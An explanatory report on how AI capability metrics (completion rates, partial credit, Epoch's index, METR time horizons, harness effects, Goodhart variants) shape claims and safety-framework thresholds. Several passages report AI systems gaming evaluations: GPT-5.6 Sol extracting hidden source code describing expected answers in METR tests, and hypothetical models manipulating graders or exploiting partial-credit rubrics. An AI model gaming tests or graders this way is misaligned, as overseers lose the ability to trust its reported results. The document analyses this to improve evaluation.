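AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a more secure simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In results published at the start of December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model had earlier had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

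Luck can't explain this gap, because twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true completion rate of at least 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. However, the models solved an easier test than AISI designed, because a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The network also had no human defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British security official who says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

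Results from a second evaluator, Irregular, suggest how large the underlying change was. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on security challenges at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level. On another Irregular test suite, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

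These gains between two models are large, but far smaller than a change from never completing the task to always completing it. They are consistent with Zero Energy's difficulty lying between the two models' abilities, but they don't rule out a new kind of ability. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that both Astra models carried out original security research, which it had not seen a model do before. Comparing the steps that GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models completed on Zero Energy would help distinguish the two explanations.

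### Finished tasks and partial credit in office work

Most office work lacks the natural sequence of steps that a network attack has. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators wrote 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which the agent can reach in any order. After the agent finishes, a scoring program inspects the computer and awards partial credit for the checkpoints reached. Binary completion counts only tasks that earn full marks.

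The researchers computed both scores for nine combinations of model and setting. In some runs the model could send several actions at once, and in others only one at a time. Seven of the nine combinations are below.

| Model | Actions at a time | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
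| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Across the table, the completion rate and the partial score rise together, but completion rises faster in proportion, from 2.8% to 20.6%, while the partial score rises from 21.5% to 54.8%. Four rows have partial scores within a point of 49%, yet their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%, a difference of about six tasks. Some of that may be noise, since the standard error on a completion rate of 15% is about 3.4 points with 108 tasks. Still, a forecaster who knew only that the next model would have a partial score of 49% couldn't say how many tasks it would finish.

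The p^L formula fails badly at converting a checkpoint pass rate into a task completion rate. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.548 would finish about one task in 11 million, but Claude Opus 4.8 finished one in five. Passed checkpoints cluster within tasks because an agent that understands a task passes most of its checkpoints, while one that misreads it may pass none.

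Completed tasks also raise the partial score, as in The Last Ones. On the tasks each model left unfinished, Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit, GPT-5.5 about 42%, and Claude Opus 4.7, when sending several actions at a time, about 38%. GPT-5.5 therefore got further than Opus 4.7 on unfinished tasks, but it completed fewer tasks. The researchers conclude that the Claude Opus models are better at turning partial progress into finished work.

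Task length affects completion much more than partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. Every model would have scored zero on a pass/fail benchmark of only the longest tasks, and a later model that finished some of them would have seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

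By August 2026 a newer model, Qwen-CUA-Max, had slightly overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 on one score but not the other. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the model completed 21.2% of the tasks, with a partial score of 53.3%. Some OSWorld 2.0 results are not comparable with these. The main official results typically come from agents that use only the mouse and keyboard on the graphical interface, but the agents in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also type commands directly into the machine.

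### A single ability scale for many benchmarks

Counting checkpoints gives a softer score for one benchmark. A fitted ability scale instead combines results from many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that an easy benchmark can separate weak models and a hard one strong models. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

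$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steepest for benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch instead places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

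This kind of model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already applied it to AI systems and noted that a small change in ability can produce a big change in the response when the slope is high.

#### FrontierMath and a steadily rising index

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI gives the result as 98%. Over about the same period, Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, about 16 points a year.

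The logistic formula can fit both facts. Suppose the best models scored 150 on the index when Tier 4 appeared, and that Tier 4 has a difficulty of 157.5 and a slope of 0.39 per index point. The difficulty and slope were chosen to reproduce the start and end scores and do not come from Epoch, so the result is an illustration rather than an explanation.

| Months after launch | Index | Score on the benchmark |
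|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 5% |
| 3 | 154 | 20% |
| 6 | 158 | 55% |
| 9 | 162 | 85% |
| 12 | 166 | 96% |

The index rises by 4 points in every row, but the benchmark score gains 65 points in the middle six months and only 11 in the last three. The benchmark would need a very steep slope, roughly ten times WinoGrande's, to produce the 65-point gain. Alternatively, mathematical ability may have risen faster than the average ability in the index. The two scores also come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43, and according to Epoch's June 2026 notes on the new version, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have scored zero on it, so the corrections alone could have raised some scores.

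#### Is the smoothness built in?

One objection to using the index as evidence of steady progress is that it's circular. The formula that produces the index from benchmark scores assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve as ability increases. Because an S-curve is steepest in the middle, the formula converts any steep rise there into a modest gain in ability, even if the models had suddenly gained a new skill.

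The objection is only partly right. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. Each model also gets a single capability value to account for its scores on every benchmark it took, so if a new model suddenly improved on all of them, its value would jump too. The index is much less informative about a sudden gain on one benchmark, because the model's scores on the others limit how much its capability value rises, and the gain appears mostly as a gap between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found such gaps on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

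Forecasters also can't use the index to predict when near-zero scores on a benchmark will start rising quickly. Until some models succeed, the data provide little information about the benchmark's difficulty or slope. Two-step forecasts have the same problem near chance level. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar scale to build a price index for AI services, found that the error in its estimates varied greatly. Epoch uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different test settings, so a model can appear more capable because it was tested with a better setup.

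#### A bend in 2024

Even on this smooth scale, progress sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of the leading models over time, and the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Reasoning models arrived during the faster period, some months after it began.

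When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of their twofold detection threshold. They find some support in another measure, METR's time horizon, whose doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. If the acceleration is real, pass/fail scoring on one benchmark can't explain it. But it would be a change in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump in ability.

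### Time horizons and what counts as a success

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures ability in units of human working time. It records how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's passes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs and β is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. For example, if h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, and the agent would succeed on 20% of 50-hour tasks.

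If ability rises steadily on this scale, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length again follows an S-curve. AISI estimates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, and if β stayed at 0.6, the success rate on ten-hour tasks would take about 20 months to rise from 20% to 80%.

Time-horizon estimates become unreliable when a model succeeds on nearly all the long tasks in a test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

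AISI ran into the same ceiling when it estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above that trend. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so those tasks can't show the limit of its ability. AISI says it's unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

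#### Cheating and passing tests

The June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on which runs were counted as successes. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
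|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the runs are the same and only the scoring differs. At one doubling every 4.2 months, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

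A pass earned without cheating can also overstate what an agent has achieved. In a 2025 research update, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. Human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use without changes, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality. This was a small study of one older model, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is today, but it shows that a steep rise in passed tests needn't mean an equally steep rise in usable work.

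METR's newer tests include work that a program can't easily check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

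Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", has no pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on speeding up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. A graded score can register small improvements, but telling them from chance takes careful checking.

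### The same model with different software

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, is an extreme case. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, gives the model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

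| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affects scores more than changing the reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scores higher with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The harness also determines whether effort seems to matter, because scores on the Provider Adapter are too close to 100% to differ much between effort levels.

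The most widely shared comparison after the launch set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. Part of the widely quoted jump therefore came from the harness, but a large difference between the models remains on the same harness.

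Other developers have reported similar effects. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company is reporting on its own product, and its result doesn't establish what Claude Opus 5 would score under ARC Prize's conditions.

ARC-AGI-3 records whether a model solves a game and compares the number of actions it takes with the median for people who completed the same level. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern in leading models, which usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have figured out how a game works. It had expected models to solve games before they could do so efficiently, which would have made efficiency a more gradual measure of progress.

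## Deciding which metric governs a claim

When OSWorld 2.0 limited its agents to one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks, more than twice the 8.3% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed. In the same runs, Opus 4.8's partial score was only about a fifth higher, at 49.3% against 41.5%. Both comparisons are correct, so anyone arguing about how much better Opus 4.8 is has to first say what they mean by "better".

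### The score that users care about

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, answered the mirage argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He accepts that some jumps smooth out under a softer metric but thinks that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 may be closer than −2.591, Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

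A simple addition problem shows what he means by arbitrary. If the right answer is 38, edit distance ranks 98 above 41, because 98 has one wrong digit and 41 has two. Ranking by the size of the error puts 41 first, because it is off by 3 and 98 is off by 60. Two reasonable partial-credit rules can therefore disagree about which of two models is better at addition. The objection is weaker against the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it is a "strictly proper" scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true probabilities. But a user still can't tell from a good Brier score whether a particular answer is right.

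Wei also argues that benchmarks act as an "optimization function" for researchers, who work to raise whatever a benchmark measures. If the headline score rewarded near misses in arithmetic, researchers would have a reason to produce more of them. This is a good argument for pass/fail scores only where passing means what users think it means. METR's reviewers found that none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code that passed the automatic tests was ready to use. Wei's claim is also about many tasks rather than all, and in some, such as drafting or translating a long document, a nearly correct result saves most of the work.

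Wei concedes that a smooth surrogate score would be very significant if it made the more important score predictable. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and he asked whether anyone could forecast a large model's loss from small models and convert the result into an exact-match score. The two-step forecasts described earlier do something close to this for multiple-choice accuracy, often to within a few points, if the small models already beat chance. Smooth scores therefore meet Wei's condition on some benchmarks, but not for abilities that no existing model shows.

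Another of Wei's replies shifts the argument to whether the jumps can be predicted. Critics had said that the jumps would disappear if researchers tested enough model sizes, since a model with 1,000,001 parameters can hardly be much better than one with 1,000,000. Wei grants that this is reasonable in theory, but says that performance would still stay flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. If that is what "emergent" means, only a successful forecast would refute the claim, not a smooth curve drawn after the event.

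### What a change of metric can settle

Schaeffer and colleagues advise researchers to treat the task and the metric as separate decisions, without insisting that the metric always be continuous. Researchers should then work out how the metric transforms the per-token error rate and design the test accordingly. For example, a model that answers perfectly 1.2% of the time will score zero on a 100-item exact-match test nearly a third of the time, so such a test needs more items.

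The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Wei is mostly concerned with which score matters, and Schaeffer and colleagues with what a jump in that score reveals about the model. Alpay and Alakkad describe a jump in a thresholded metric as evidence about the metric and the point where the model crosses the threshold. A customer can have good reason to care that a model now passes, but the pass doesn't by itself justify inferring that something inside the model changed suddenly.

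The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two in a blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the height varies from jump to jump with a standard deviation of 5 cm, raising the average from 90 to 110 cm increases the success rate from 2% to 98%.

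Barak agrees with the mirage argument that many abrupt curves disappear when the metric changes, but he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get several steps right in sequence, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. The steep curve then reflects the task itself rather than the researcher's choice of metric. He adds that we often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved it. Even if we can forecast a model's loss precisely, we may not be able to tell which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

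The argument depends mostly on its last step. A forecaster who knows that a task has 32 steps, and knows the success rate at each, can multiply those rates to get the chance of finishing, however steep the curve. Forecasting is harder when the steps are unknown. AISI could count the steps in The Last Ones because its staff had planned the attack route. Its later simulation, Zero Energy, had no planted route, and AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. We would expect this kind of failure if Barak's argument is right, though one wrong forecast isn't much evidence.

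Barak also mentions a case in which a continuous score doesn't reveal gradual progress. He and five colleagues studied networks learning parities, which means working out whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly. Progress was more gradual only in the weights the network gave to the relevant positions, and researchers have to look inside the network to see those.

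Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, worries that the debate could reduce emergence to the steepness of a curve. He reads the work on loss thresholds as shifting attention to baselines, so that a rise matters in practice when it takes a model from below a relevant baseline to above it, even on a continuous score. This helps, but it leaves open which baseline is relevant. Researchers usually use random guessing, which would score 25% on four-option questions. A model that scores 30% beats that baseline but would be useless to a law firm, whose baseline might be a trainee's accuracy.

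### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Schaeffer and colleagues observe that, for a fixed task and model family, a researcher can choose one metric to create an emergent ability and another to remove it. For example, a developer who wants to advertise a breakthrough can report the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, and a sceptic can report the partial score.

A sceptic can choose a misleading metric as easily as a developer can. Suppose a spreadsheet task gives 90 points for layout and 10 for the correct total. If the old model gets every total wrong and the new one gets every total right, with no change in layout, the score rises by only 10 points. Some score will almost always show no jump, so finding one is little evidence against a jump unless it measures the ability in question.

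Testing many metrics also produces false jumps by luck. Suppose a researcher tries ten metrics, and each has a 5% chance of showing a jump when nothing has happened. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false jump is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If each metric has a 5% false-positive rate and the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% with ten metrics and 86% with 39. Lowering the rate to 0.5% for each of the ten metrics brings the combined chance back to about 5%. In practice, the metrics usually share the same model outputs and tend to agree, which lowers the risk. If all ten always agreed, the combined chance would be 5% even with a 5% rate for each metric.

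The same arithmetic helps a sceptic. If a jump is real and each of ten independent metrics has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that claims of emergence may reflect chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate roughly 10⁶ combinations in BIG-Bench from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, but the product of those figures is 88,000. Even that looks too high, because BIG-Bench has only 39 preferred metrics in total, and some of them, such as a gender bias score, make no sense for arithmetic. With three metrics per task there would be 6,600 combinations. The warning would still hold, because if one in 1,000 of those showed a jump by chance, there would be six or seven false jumps.

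Chance can only explain jumps that are small compared with the noise. On a four-option test with 32 questions, two models that are both guessing will often differ by 10 points or more. GPT-3's rise on MMLU from 26.0% to 43.9% was measured on thousands of questions, and luck would not produce it in any plausible number of comparisons.

One safeguard is to require several metrics to jump together. In Hong and Hong's small Shakespeare model, several continuous measures of the generated text, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training, which they take as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because all of these measures describe the same text. Once a model starts writing whole words, its word lengths and vocabulary are bound to change together.

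### Four ways a target score can go wrong

The choice of metric can also affect the models themselves, because developers have a reason to raise or lower a score that determines whether a model counts as a breakthrough or as dangerous. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, all of which can affect benchmark scores.

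Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model. Their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the test's noise. If the top version scores 6 points above average, its true ability is probably only about 3 points above, because the developer has selected for luck as well as skill. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, this seems the easiest variant to address, since Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected luck.

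Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a score beyond the range in which anyone has checked what it measures. For example, weak agents that complete more steps of a simulated attack may also be better at every kind of step. A developer might then select for step count until its agents reach step 25 of 32. If the last seven steps need a different skill, step count is no longer a good predictor of which agents will finish. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change in behaviour is sharp.

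In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score without affecting the goal. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU largely to models learning the multiple-choice format. A developer who trains a model to answer with a single letter could therefore raise its MMLU score without teaching it any law or medicine.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests has the same structure, because METR gave credit for passed tests and the model found an easier way to produce them.

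The distinction between regressional and adversarial cases is useful to an evaluator, despite objections to both categories, because the remedies differ. Retesting the winner on fresh questions corrects for luck but not for cheating, which someone has to catch by reading the agent's transcripts. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about.

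The size of the damage also depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores. This matters for open-ended scales such as METR's time horizon. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes raised its estimated time horizon more than twentyfold. If an evaluator did this for every model, the top-ranked models could be mostly those that cheat most effectively.

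### Gaming rubrics and model graders

Partial credit can reward an agent that never finishes a task. Suppose each task in an expenses benchmark has ten checkpoints, and six of them require only opening the right files and filling in names and dates. An agent that does only those six earns 60% on every task and never submits a claim. A developer who trained on the partial score might end up with this agent. Pass/fail scoring would give it zero, but pass/fail scoring depends entirely on the final check, so an agent that can pass that check without doing the task gets full marks.

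Many kinds of work, such as essays or research plans, have no checkpoints that a program can inspect. Evaluators can have another model grade such work, but a learned grader may reward the wrong features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examines this problem in reward models, which learn to imitate a better but more expensive source of ratings and then serve as a training target. In the paper's example, informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a grader may learn to reward length. Training against that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

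If a grader on a ten-point scale gives half a point for every extra 100 words, a model that lengthens its answers from 200 to 600 words gains two points without making them any better. If successive models wrote gradually longer answers, a plot of their scores would look like steady improvement, without the sudden jump that usually makes people suspicious.

The 2022 paper describes adversarial Goodhart as a model actively manipulating the grader. A model could, for example, claim in its answer that a reviewer has already approved the work. The paper says this was not expected in its experiments because the models weren't powerful enough, but that later systems might well become capable of it, and its results might then break down. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests rather than persuading a grader, but we can no longer assume that models are too weak to game their evaluations.

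An evaluator can limit these problems by having people regrade a sample of the answers. If the model grader's scores rise and the human scores don't, the tested model has probably only gotten better at producing answers that the grader scores highly.

### Matching the metric to the claim

Every score has weaknesses, so it makes sense to choose the metric based on the claim. In the table below, the governing metric should be used to judge whether the claim is true, and the companion metric helps interpret the result.

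| Claim | Governing metric | Companion metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: "the model can do this job" | Completion to the standard that the user needs | Partial credit, or the cost of repairing the output | A wrong total is worthless to the user, but an 80% finished report may not be |
| Hazard: "the model can do this harm" | Completion of the whole harmful task, over many attempts | Steps completed, with an alert level set well below completion | The harm comes from success, but safeguards take time to prepare |
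| Forecast: "the next model will do this" | Whichever score best predicts the target on models left out of the fit | The target score itself | A smooth curve has no value as a forecast unless it predicts the score of interest |
| Change inside the model: "something reorganised suddenly" | Internal measurements, supported by experiments on the mechanism | Loss and task scores from the same training run | A jump in behaviour can come from the scoring, and a gradual internal change can produce a sudden one |

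A completion rate alone can badly understate a hazard, because an attacker can keep trying. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps finishes only 3.4% of the time. An evaluator who ran it ten times would see no completions about 70% of the time, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator could at least see partial progress in the average number of steps completed, which is nearly nine.

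Claims about the inside of a model are the hardest to settle. Physicists who study a change of state usually have an agreed quantity to plot, called an order parameter. For a magnet, this is the magnetisation, which is zero above a critical temperature and non-zero below it. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, reports that AI researchers are struggling to agree on any metric that shows clear discontinuities. It adds that even in physics, true discontinuities exist only in infinitely large systems, and that detecting them in simulations of finite systems requires care.

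In the monograph discussed earlier, Zhao asks for experiments that intervene on the mechanism. A researcher might disable a component (ablation) or copy internal activity from one run of the model into another (activation patching) to see whether the ability disappears or returns. Zhao also wants researchers who make claims about what a model learned in training to compare prompts with and without worked examples, because some apparent abilities depend on the model inferring the task from those examples. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, and that it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

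### Thresholds and early warnings in safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that define when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The danger lies at a threshold, so these frameworks must give the company a way to know that a model is approaching it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. It also sets an alert threshold a safety buffer below each level, to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

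The buffer's required size depends on the metric. If a score rises by 4 points a month and Google reassesses every five months, a 20-point buffer is enough. A completion rate rises less evenly. In the 32-step example, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the completion rate from 3% to 52%, so an alert set at 20% could come too late. The average number of steps completed rises from about 9 to 23 over the same range, which leaves more room for a warning. Google can base its alert thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information, so it needn't use partial credit. The framework does allow Google to test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer.

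It also allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was too sensitive. But the company can then change its own threshold after seeing the result, and the same freedom makes the choice of metric suspect elsewhere.

Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but less extreme. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from AI research and misaligned models, but they don't cover cyberattacks yet.

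OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the change, admits that one could call the lower levels non-functional, because every decent model was going to reach Medium anyway. It still regards their removal as a loss, because they let people place models on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0 and discuss how far each had got.

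OpenAI first warned that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that it had. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model with suitable tools and access can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. This definition requires complete success, so a high partial score wouldn't meet it. By then OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

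Anthropic's original policy depended on early warning even more directly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company as having promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It could keep that promise only if it saw that level coming. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, from April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer could ask why a report relies on one score when another from the same runs would have looked worse.

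## Testing whether an apparent jump survives a softer rubric

Suppose a developer tests five models on sums with five-token answers. Each model used four times as much training compute as the one before. The share of fully correct answers rises from 0.5% to 77%, mostly in a single step. The table gives two invented series that both fit this description. By the earlier p^L formula, exact match is per-token accuracy to the fifth power.

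| Model | A: per-token accuracy | A: exact match | B: per-token accuracy | B: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 11.6% | 0.41 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 32.8% | 0.90 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.95 | 77.4% |

Series A and B both look like breakthroughs on exact match, but their per-token accuracy differs. In A, it rises by 15 points at every step, so A's jump comes from the exact-match metric. In B, it rises by 3 points at a time and then by 49, so B's jump remains under the softer metric.

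Real cases are rarely this simple, because scores are noisy, errors depend on one another and the softer score may be a poor measure. A fuller test has eight steps. In the last column, "synthesis" marks anything inferred from the evidence in earlier sections rather than taken from a published protocol. The order of the steps is also a synthesis.

| Step | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and both metrics in advance | Nobody can then pick the metric that gives the answer they want | Standard in clinical trials; researchers proposed it for capability claims in 2026 |
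| 2. Rescore the same outputs, with the harness unchanged | Only the scoring can then explain a difference between the curves | Established practice |
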